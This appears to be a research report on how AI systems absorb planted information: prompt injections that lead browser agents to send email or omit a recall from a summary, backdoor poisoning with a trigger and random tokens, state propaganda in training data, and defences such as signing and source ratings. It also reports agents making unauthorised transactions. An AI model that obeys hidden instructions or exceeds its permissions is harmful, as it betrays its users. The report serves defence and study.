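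The Fable 5.1 result arose because a safeguard against cybersecurity misuse made attacks through hidden instructions easier. When a filter detects a possible cybersecurity request, Anthropic's system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the system passed on about 64 percent of requests, and every successful attack came from one of these. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is good evidence for the newer model, though the filter may have diverted the most dangerous attacks and left it the easier ones. For the user, it makes little difference which model carried out the attacker's instruction.

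Anthropic calls the test highly permissive. Real attackers usually don't know exactly what task an agent is doing, and repeated attempts can give them away. But they can practise on their own accounts before publishing a page, and they need only one version that works. Human attackers may also find methods that automated ones miss, since Anthropic says its human testers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks.

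Anthropic reports that no attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 110 browser test environments, with ten attempts in each, when its strongest safeguards were on. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in ten environments. The first result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and were not adapted to the safeguards.

OpenAI updated its browser agent, Atlas, in December 2025 after its own testers found a new class of attacks. The company warned that the problem was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). The newer models are much harder to attack, but the tests with Shade support that warning.

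### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Some defences assume that a model will sometimes follow instructions hidden in a page, so they try to limit the damage. One approach separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and plans the steps, such as searching, summarising five pages and emailing the result to the press office. A second model reads the pages but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and never treats the second model's output as a command.

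In the dairy example, this would stop the email to the stranger, because the plan fixed the recipient before the agent opened any page. It would not protect the summary, because the model that writes it also reads the magazine's page and could still leave out the recall. The separation is also hard to maintain when the next step depends on a page's content, as when an agent follows installation instructions. Khodayari and colleagues write that such isolation works in controlled settings, but that how well it works against injections found on real web pages remains unclear.

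An agent can also ask its user before it does anything important. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. It gave the models a written policy on when to stop for approval, such as before a purchase. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. GPT-6 Astra had less room to improve, and its overall rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent.

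Those tests looked at mistakes in general, so they are only indirect evidence about injections. The policy was an instruction to the model, and a page that can make a model ignore its user might also make it skip asking for confirmation. A confirmation box that the software always shows before an email goes out would be more reliable. But people who see such boxes all day may approve them without reading, and no box appears when an injection only alters a summary.

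### Why a fact-check does not help

Unlike the fake Polish mobilisation dispatch and the invented speech by Qatar's Emir, a hidden instruction doesn't have to be plausible. It can also get the attacker a private file or a payment, which a false claim seldom does directly. But it works only on systems that read the page, and can make them do only what their permissions allow, whereas a false claim can spread from person to person without further effort by the attacker.

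Fact-checkers ask whether a statement is true, and an instruction to leave out a recall is neither true nor false. Checking the agent's summary would not reveal the omission either, because each sentence in it could be correct. The press office would have to read the original pages to notice that the recall was missing, which is the work the agent was supposed to save it.

Comparing sources doesn't reliably help either. If one page in five gives a false date for the recall, the other four can outweigh it. But if that page contains a hidden instruction to leave the recall out and the model follows it, the summary will omit the recall even if the other four pages report it correctly.

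Because an instruction has to address the machine somehow, it can be easier to recognise than a subtle lie. The filter that Giri and colleagues built for retrieval systems, for example, was far better at catching planted instructions than altered facts. Security staff who can examine a page's code and the agent's record of its actions are therefore best placed to find an injection. In a newsroom, they would need to work with the fact-checkers, who would see only the finished summary.

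If a publisher deletes a hidden instruction from its page, agents that visit later won't encounter it. But the deletion can't recall an email that an agent has already sent, and an instruction saved in an assistant's memory stays there until someone removes it. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

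## Poisoned documents in training data

A trained model keeps what it learned from a false page even after the page is gone, so researchers have tried to measure how much planted text it takes to alter a model. In October 2025, one team showed that 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes write gibberish whenever they were given a certain phrase. Planted text can also shift a model's beliefs, though later training removed much of the effect in some experiments. Audits have found a lot of Russian and Chinese state media in real training data, but they have not shown that any model learned from the Pravda network's pages.

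### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the 250-document experiment jointly. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch and planted a backdoor in them, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and a model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish after it.

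Each planted document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes).

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the training text of models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The researchers gave the models 300 test passages with and without the trigger and measured how random the continuations were. Planting 250 documents created the backdoor at every model size, but planting 100 didn't reliably create it at any size. Without the trigger, the models' output was normal, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

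The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training text, that is:

- for the 13-billion-parameter model, 420,000 out of 260 billion, which is 0.00016 percent, or one token in about 620,000;
- for the 600-million-parameter model, 420,000 out of 12 billion, which is 0.0035 percent, or one token in about 29,000.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text. If that share had been 0.0035 percent for models of every size, the attack on the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

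Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. The trigger probably also helps because it hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so billions of extra tokens don't change what the model learns to output after it.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds in larger models or with more complex behaviour. Thirteen billion parameters is small by current standards, and training sets have grown too. The English part of FineWeb, an open training set of filtered web pages, has more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026). In a set of that size, 250 documents would supply about one token in 36 million.

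The experiment also stopped before post-training, in which developers turn a model that only continues text into a chatbot. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor.

### Do 250 articles change a belief?

DFRLab cites the experiment as evidence that 250 documents can "compromise the answers" of highly capable models, but the documents affected only answers to prompts containing the trigger, which users would hardly ever type by accident. The experiment planted a malfunction and did not test whether a model would adopt a false claim, so it doesn't show that 250 articles alleging American biological weapons in Ukraine would make a chatbot repeat the allegation. Those articles would have to change answers to ordinary questions, despite everything else about Ukraine in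 the training data.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues had tested both kinds of attack a year earlier in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and made 0.1 percent of the text malicious. Some of it was invented conversations that favoured one product over another or got a factual comparison wrong. After post-training, the models were still biased towards the planted answers. One model's output described Texas as slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

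But 0.1 percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, about 240 times as many as in the 250-document experiment. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller proportions only for the gibberish attack, which survived post-training at 0.001 percent. A backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests did not survive even at 0.1 percent.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried smaller doses of belief. They planted short question-and-answer comments that favoured, for example, Citroën over Renault, then measured how often a model found the favoured answer more likely. They give each dose as a share of the training text, but it can be converted into tokens, because each model read about 40 tokens per parameter:

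| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens, roughly | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before post-training, similar amounts of planted text had similar effects, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much ordinary text. For simple preferences too, the number of planted tokens may therefore matter more than their share of the training data. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, about 520,000 planted tokens shifted the preference by 11 points. That is only slightly more text than in the 250-document experiment, but at about 40 words a comment, it would take roughly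 10,000 comments.

Post-training removed most of the shift in the larger models. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that poisoning persisted, but they used larger models, more planted text and different post-training. Graf and colleagues tested only three pairs of companies, so a shift of one or two points may be noise. A preference between two carmakers is probably easier to plant than a claim that thousands of other pages contradict. Neither study establishes how many articles it would take to spread a political falsehood.

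A small amount of medical misinformation in training data can make a model more harmful. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001 percent of the tokens in the Pile, a well-known training set, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors but did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a modest increase in harmful answers of 4.8 percent.

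### Arson arrests that outlast their number

A model can also lose a false detail but retain the story around it. During Australia's January 2020 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, further trained the model Qwen3.5 on text that included 100 passages from these posts. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Of 36 answers, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so searching for "183" would have missed more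 than half of the false answers.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts led to the false story. When passages gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58 percent of answers included the claim that people had been arrested. None did when passages gave the false number but described the charges accurately. A fact-check that corrects only the number would therefore leave in place the false claim about arrests, which is the more durable part of the story.

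The false passages made up 1.76 percent of the additional training text, nearly 18 times the share that Zhang and colleagues used, and they came at the end of the model's training. The experiment is good evidence of which parts of a false story a model retains, but it provides little evidence of how often a real operation would succeed in planting one.

### Getting past the filters

A planted page has to survive several rounds of selection before any model learns from it. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on other people's websites, which an attacker could post automatically. They took real pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies, without posting anything online. Then they processed the pages with the open-source tools behind Dolma 3, a recent training set:

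1. About 3.4 percent of the pages had comments.
2. The software that extracts plain text kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments.
3. Of the pages that remained, 28.8 percent passed simple rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4 percent passed the English-language filter, and 47.1 percent of the rest passed a quality filter. Together, the three filters let through about 5.5 percent.

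Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 by 0.055 gives about 0.0013, so a comment aimed at a random page would have a 0.13 percent chance of reaching the training set. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments in. But most of those pages have no comments, and an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 pages, if the sites accepted the posts.

The attack is still harder than one might expect from the 250-document figure. Planted comments were far shorter than the 1,680-token documents that Souly and colleagues used, averaging 37.5 words. Websites may also block automated posts, and companies with private training sets may filter more strictly.

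Pages with the original comments passed the filters 7.2 percent of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. The filters check whether a page reads like decent English prose, so a well-written false claim can pass.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims, probably because a good paraphrase keeps a text's meaning whether or not it is true.

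### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

In April 2026, DFRLab published an audit of propaganda in Common Crawl. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site, compared with 37 a year earlier. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. But even if all 40,000 had been in a single monthly crawl, which contains about 2 billion pages, they would have made up one page in 50,000.

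To see whether propaganda had reached an actual model, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of a known article and let the model continue it. This is a large model from Meta that has had no chatbot training, which makes it more likely to recite text it has memorised. The results varied by operation:

- **RT:** The model completed a January 2023 article about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
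- **Doppelgänger:** DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to this long-running Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.
- **Glassbridge:** Common Crawl had saved only empty shells of the pages that DFRLab checked from this network of Chinese public relations firms. The pages load their text with JavaScript, code that runs in a visitor's browser, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run it. But some paid press releases on the network's sites were readable, and the model recited one about a Chinese state television documentary almost word for word.

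JavaScript also kept advertisements out of the training data in Graf's tests. An operation's web design can therefore matter more than how much it publishes.

The test could not show whether models had learned from the Pravda network. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab describes the model as about two generations behind the leading ones. DFRLab also warns that a page in Common Crawl may never be used to train a model, because developers such as Meta filter the archive first. It still writes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses", a stronger claim than its evidence supports.

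Llama's recitation of the RT article shows that the text was very likely in its training data, though perhaps as a copy on another site. It doesn't show that Llama's answers to users would include the claim that the laboratories exist. A model can also learn a claim without memorising an article's wording, so the absence of recited Doppelgänger text is only weak evidence that the operation had no influence.

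An earlier count, in Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners*, was much larger but probably includes unrelated newspapers. It found nearly 2 million non-English documents from 2024 in Common Crawl that came from a list of "Pravda" domains. The count begins in 2013, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. *Pravda* means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and both Ukraine and Slovakia have established news outlets with that name. Brandizzi classed only 2.68 percent of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

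### State media in training sets

State media outlets contribute far more text to training sets than the sites that copy them do. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles from 136 countries in FineWeb, including some from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC. Russian outlets accounted for 8.26 million of the English pages collected between 2013 and 2025. That is about 200 times the number of English Pravda pages in DFRLab's audit, although the periods differ and Li's figure counts a page again each time it appears in a new crawl. A developer who blocked every Pravda site would still keep most of the original state media articles.

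State media still made up only 0.19 percent of FineWeb's English pages in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent. Much of the final jump came after 2024, when independent publishers increasingly blocked crawlers, so the controlled outlets gained share without having to publish more. The figures depend on how researchers classify each outlet, and an older classification gives a rise from 33 to 82 percent.

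The shares are much higher in languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8 percent of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian, and more than half of the state media pages came from controlled outlets.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for copied text instead of web addresses. They searched CulturaX, another open training set drawn from Common Crawl, and found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. These documents made up 1.64 percent of the Chinese text and outnumbered those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

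Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. These make up about 0.2 percent of the Chinese documents, the same share that Li and colleagues found in FineWeb by searching for state media web addresses. The two training sets differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that a filter based on web addresses would miss most of the copies.

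Waight and colleagues then tested what such text does to a model. They trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 further on Chinese documents, then gave it ordinary post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. Other Chinese text, including a random sample of web pages, also made the answers more favourable, but less so, which means part of the effect came from training on Chinese text in general.

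Commercial models show a pattern that fits this result. Waight and colleagues report that human raters compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 percent of comparisons. They also found that, across 37 countries, models' answers were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They have since repeated several of these tests on newer models, with similar results. Censorship could produce the same pattern by removing criticism from the web, even if no state article entered the training data. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, and base their argument on the combined evidence.

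They also think this influence has so far been unintentional. China's government was writing its news for Chinese readers long before chatbots existed. Yet there is better evidence that this material affects models than that the Pravda network does, even though many researchers believe the network is aimed at AI.

### What better filtering could do

Developers can easily remove a known operation's pages before training. A blocklist of web addresses would have excluded the 40,000 English Pravda pages, and DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl for this reason. Smaller developers and those who release open models would benefit most, because they rely more on public archives and tend to filter them less carefully.

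Quality scores are a poor substitute for such lists. Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a training set that the chipmaker Nvidia had filtered and sorted by quality. The "Pravda" domains supplied 30 documents per million in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi sees this as a sign that filters miss subtle propaganda. The filter may have scored the documents correctly if many of them came from ordinary newspapers, but it evidently didn't check who had published them.

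Graf and colleagues propose treating comments separately from the main text of a page, or removing them. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to find recently added text. These measures would help against planted comments, but not against an operation that publishes on websites it owns.

Blocking state media would remove more than a sixth of the Uyghur text in FineWeb, and a simple rule would exclude the BBC along with RT. It would also leave the copied Chinese articles on other sites. Matching the text, as Waight and colleagues did, could find those copies, but a developer would need a collection of the originals for every government concerned. Matching might also flag a newspaper that quotes a government statement to criticise it.

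### Is a full retrain the only remedy?

Further training can reduce the effects of poisoning without a full retrain. Post-training removed most of the planted preference from the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested, and it overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests in Zhang's models. Clean training also weakened the language-switching backdoor in Souly's experiment. DFRLab writes that once harmful content is in a model's weights (its trained parameters), "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain", but these experiments don't support so strong a claim.

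Developers can also check a model's answers without changing the model. Alber and colleagues compared medical answers with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The review of clinical uses gives a precision of 81.3 percent, so nearly one in five warnings was false. The method relies on a database of settled facts, and no comparable database exists for politics.

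But further training on clean text doesn't always remove a falsehood. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals for some countries, such as Berlin for France, and then continued training on clean text that didn't mention those countries. The number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true capitals worked better, at least on direct questions. The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96 percent or more of comparisons. Tian and Rizoiu then tested them with a game. Each model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital was among four listed cities, and a fixed program used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The program picked the right city only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. It was right 88.4 percent of the time with models that had received the same correction but had never learned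 the false capitals.

In that version, false statements had replaced the true ones in the training text, which no propagandist could do to the whole web. Adding false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens online, did much less damage, and the program was still right 82.7 percent of the time after correction. The correction tests used small models and few runs, so they show that a repaired answer can hide remaining damage, but they don't establish that it usually does.

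A developer can correct only the problems it knows about. If a model repeats a false claim about arson arrests, the developer can write accurate examples and train on them. But a model with a backdoor will behave normally in every test that doesn't include the trigger, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can easily miss it. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training documents without making the model worse. Retraining from scratch without those documents is therefore the surest way to remove their influence, though there are other ways to stop a model from repeating a false claim.

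A full retrain would also fail if the developer reused the same data, or removed the Pravda pages but kept copies of the articles on other sites. Companies regularly train new models anyway, so they can use a cleaner training set for the next one. That doesn't help people who have already downloaded an open model such as Llama 3.1, because Meta can't change their copies.

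## Signatures, source ratings and corrections

Publishers and AI companies can sign what they issue, rate the sources they use and correct what turns out to be false, but each remedy would have stopped only some of the planted items. Requiring signatures could have exposed the fake Walmart press release about Litecoin, but not a dispatch sent from inside a hacked news agency. Source ratings could have kept the imitation Michigan newspapers out of ChatGPT's answers, but newsrooms that trusted their agencies would still have received the SalamPix pictures. Corrections often fail to reach trained models. In a 2026 test using well-known retracted papers, each of three models failed to identify more than 80 percent of them as retracted.

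### How a signed picture works

The main standard for signing media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a demonstration with a camera that supports the standard:

1. The camera writes a manifest, a record of how the file originated. Editing software can later add what it changed and whether it used AI.
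2. The camera computes a hash, a code that changes if the picture does, and puts it in the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key. Nobody can produce a matching signature without that key, but anyone can check the signature with a second, public key.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an approved authority vouches for the owner of the public key.
5. An editor's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

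If somebody adds smoke to the picture, the hash no longer matches. If they also replace the hash in the manifest, the signature no longer matches. They could sign the altered picture themselves, but only with a different key.

The camera's certificate identifies the device, so a publisher adds its own name with a second certificate. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, describes a list of verified publishers for this purpose in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026). IPTC confirms that the listed publishers publish news but doesn't judge the quality or truth of that news.

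Leica sold the first consumer camera that signs photos at the moment of capture in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Nikon, Canon, Sony and Google's Pixel phones followed. Apple's iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September 2026, also signs photo data at capture, according to *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026). OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach C2PA records to AI-generated content. News organisations have been slower to adopt signing. France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast, but IPTC names no news agency among its examples of working systems.

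### What a signature would have caught

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered the signed parts since, but not whether the content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that judging that depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

The person behind the Walmart hoax had an account at GlobeNewswire but presumably not Walmart's signing key, so newsrooms that required Walmart's signature would have rejected the release. GlobeNewswire's signature would not have helped, because GlobeNewswire did distribute the release. The hackers who took over AP's Twitter account might also have lacked AP's key. But the Polish Press Agency's hacked system would have signed the forged dispatch unless the agency had required a second employee to approve each signature, which would have slowed publication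 somewhat.

SalamPix's fakes would probably have arrived unsigned, but so would most genuine pictures from Iran. An image generator may attach a record identifying the picture as AI-generated, but a screenshot removes it. Even LinkedIn, which displays C2PA information beside pictures, strips it from the copies it shows. An agency could accept only pictures signed by a camera, though that would exclude pictures from many real witnesses. The agency would also have to rule out photographs of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks for these by testing whether the subject was three-dimensional.

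To protect sources, IPTC recommends that publishers strip all earlier C2PA records and sign the file again with only the details they are willing to vouch for. This is sensible for a photographer in danger in Tehran, but it could have made the SalamPix affair worse. Newsrooms found the suspect pictures by searching for a credit line naming SalamPix, and they would have had nothing to search for if every agency in the chain had removed the earlier names.

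Signing keys can also leak or be misused. A researcher got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of Adobe's checking tools still showed the signature as valid, while another company's tool showed it as invalid. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. They also changed the location stored in a Pixel photograph, and the checking tool did not detect the change.

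IPTC replies that recent versions of the C2PA standard have fixed problems in early ones, for example by requiring secure timestamps, but it doesn't mention revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues agree that one version adopted some of their suggestions, but write that the next, from April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns. Their advice not to rely on C2PA for journalism yet is right if relying on it means treating a valid signature as proof. A broken signature is still a good reason to look at a picture more closely.

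### Rating the source instead of the item

A blocklist names sites that a search tool must leave out, and an allowlist names the only sites it may use. With ratings, the tool can rank a less reliable source lower without excluding it. Suppose a propaganda page scores 0.9 for how well it matches a question and 0.4 for reliability, while a newspaper article scores 0.7 and 0.9. By match alone, the propaganda page ranks first. If the tool multiplies the two scores, the newspaper article ranks first, with 0.63 against 0.36. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this on 120 health documents and found that the method retrieved less planted material. The test was small, and it mainly shows that the method works when the ratings are right.

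There is less evidence from real products. In June 2026 NewsGuard launched a chatbot that uses only 12,000 of the more than 36,000 sources the company has rated. NewsGuard (2026) contrasts the chatbot with leading AI models, which it says spread false claims 35 percent of the time, but gives no error rate for the chatbot itself. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Better filtering might have prevented some of those failures, but obscure questions could also have caused both the failures and the use of state-aligned sources.

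A short blocklist can sometimes remove many of the malicious sites that appear in search results. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that security checks flagged 439 of 125,555 domains in search results as malicious. A tenth of the flagged domains, about 44, accounted for 59 percent of malicious appearances. These domains were security threats rather than propaganda sites, and propaganda operators may adapt more easily. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network's sites directly in March 2025, but then cited the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

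Blocklists also lag behind new sites such as the Kalamazoo Beacon. An allowlist would have excluded the Beacon from its first day, but also any genuine newspaper founded that month. Using a model to rate sites doesn't solve this. In one example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), a Llama model correctly gave an unreliable site a low rating, but it did so because it couldn't find any information about the site. An honest new site would have got the same rating.

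Allowlists tend to favour established institutions. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a Japanese fact-checking benchmark, has an allowlist of 1,397 domains that excludes blogs. Most of the domains belonged to companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, and another 322 had appeared at least twice as references on certain Japanese Wikipedia pages. A similar citation rule for Russian Wikipedia could have admitted some of the Pravda sites, which Russian Wikipedia cited hundreds of times. NewsGuard's list is broader and includes local start-ups and one-person newsletters, but its staff have to assess each of them.

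Source ratings describe whole websites, so they can miss a single false page that an attacker plants on a reputable site. No list of websites would have stopped the forged Polish dispatch, since any sensible allowlist would include the national news agency. Fraudsters also put false support numbers on government and university websites, which tend to have good reputations.

Ratings also give power to whoever makes them. NewsGuard gives the conservative American network Newsmax 20 points out of 100, and a Newsmax spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that NewsGuard's purpose was to deprive conservative media of advertising. Sibarium (2026) objects in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* that China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, scores more than twice as high as Newsmax and that NewsGuard offers its ratings to AI companies. This is a fair challenge to using a single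 score, because China Daily might report an earthquake accurately and still be a poor source on China's leaders.

Governments can put pressure on raters too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records in 2025 while investigating alleged advertising boycotts. It withdrew the demand in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026). But the FTC still forbids the advertising group Omnicom from using outside news ratings, as a condition of a merger, according to *A First Amendment Win*, an article by R Street, a think tank that opposes the restriction. Getting rid of outside raters wouldn't remove the power to favor some sources over others, because search engines have to rank sources anyway, usually by rules that outsiders can't inspect.

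### Ten reports, one source

Even a highly rated source can be wrong, so the usual safeguard is to check a second one. This helps only if the second source obtained the information independently.

Suppose ten websites report that a bank has failed. An editor initially thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, and such a report is four times as likely to appear if the bank has failed as if it hasn't. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by four ten times, to more than a million to one. But if nine of the sites reprinted the tenth, and would have done so whether or not the bank had failed, the odds are still 4 to 1.

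Many reports fall somewhere between a copy and an independent account. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for sources whose errors follow a bell curve, are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ. Together, k of them are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Ten are worth ten if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), about 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and one if they are all copies (ρ = 1).

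Copies are common in news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 percent of 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is higher because their sample left out most of the archive, including many matching articles. Agency stories were the largest group of copies, but newspapers with the same owner also shared a lot of material.

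They then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by one report or by three identical reports from different outlets. In a third version, a note said that the three were reprints of one wire story. The table shows how often each model accepted the claim:

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
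| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, including true ones. This was an overcorrection, because three reprints are still worth one report, and the model had accepted a single report 64 percent of the time.

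Newer models follow instructions about sources better, which can make their estimates worse when the instructions are wrong. In one test, Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases where the reports' errors were in fact independent. They ignored four useful reports out of six, and their probability estimates were typically off by about 20 percentage points. The Cochrane Handbook has a more careful rule for medical reviewers. It tells them to link papers that describe the same study but keep the useful information from each, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026).

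An AI system first has to work out which reports share an origin. Metales and colleagues used software that looks for shared runs of five words. The software found 92 percent of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that AI models had reworded. A second test checks whether a report adds names, numbers or other details missing from an earlier one. It caught 81 to 91 percent of the AI rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17 percent of ordinary articles that shared a source, because journalists usually add their own details.

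Even so, removing the copies helped. The researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. It accepted 9 percent of the false claims spread by exact copies, down from more than half. When the copies were rewrites with invented details, it accepted 34 percent. Neither test works against outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

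### Do corrections arrive?

Nobody appears to have measured how often a kill notice reaches search indexes or the stored pages that AI systems use. The nearest evidence concerns retracted scientific papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 papers that had attracted wide attention before journals retracted them. All the retractions came at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS identified 18 percent of the papers as retracted, compared with 16 percent for Google's Gemma 3 and 12 percent for DeepSeek R1.

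The models almost never called a sound paper retracted, so they had learned something about retractions. But even when they correctly identified a retracted paper, they often made up the reason. They had no web access, and a chatbot that searches for a retraction notice could do much better. It would have to search without being asked, however, because someone who asks about a treatment is unlikely to ask whether a journal has retracted the study behind it.

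Asking a second model would have helped little. All three models missed the same 125 papers, when about 98 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that when AI agents share a model family or document collection, their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

The models did much better when the correction was part of the text. Thelwall's comparison set accidentally included three papers with "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine answers. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that the headline is a safer place for a correction, provided the system keeps the headline with every passage. A kill notice is sent separately from the story it withdraws, so an AI system can have the story without the notice. A note at the foot of a web page can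 also be lost if a retrieval system fetches only the passage with the false claim.

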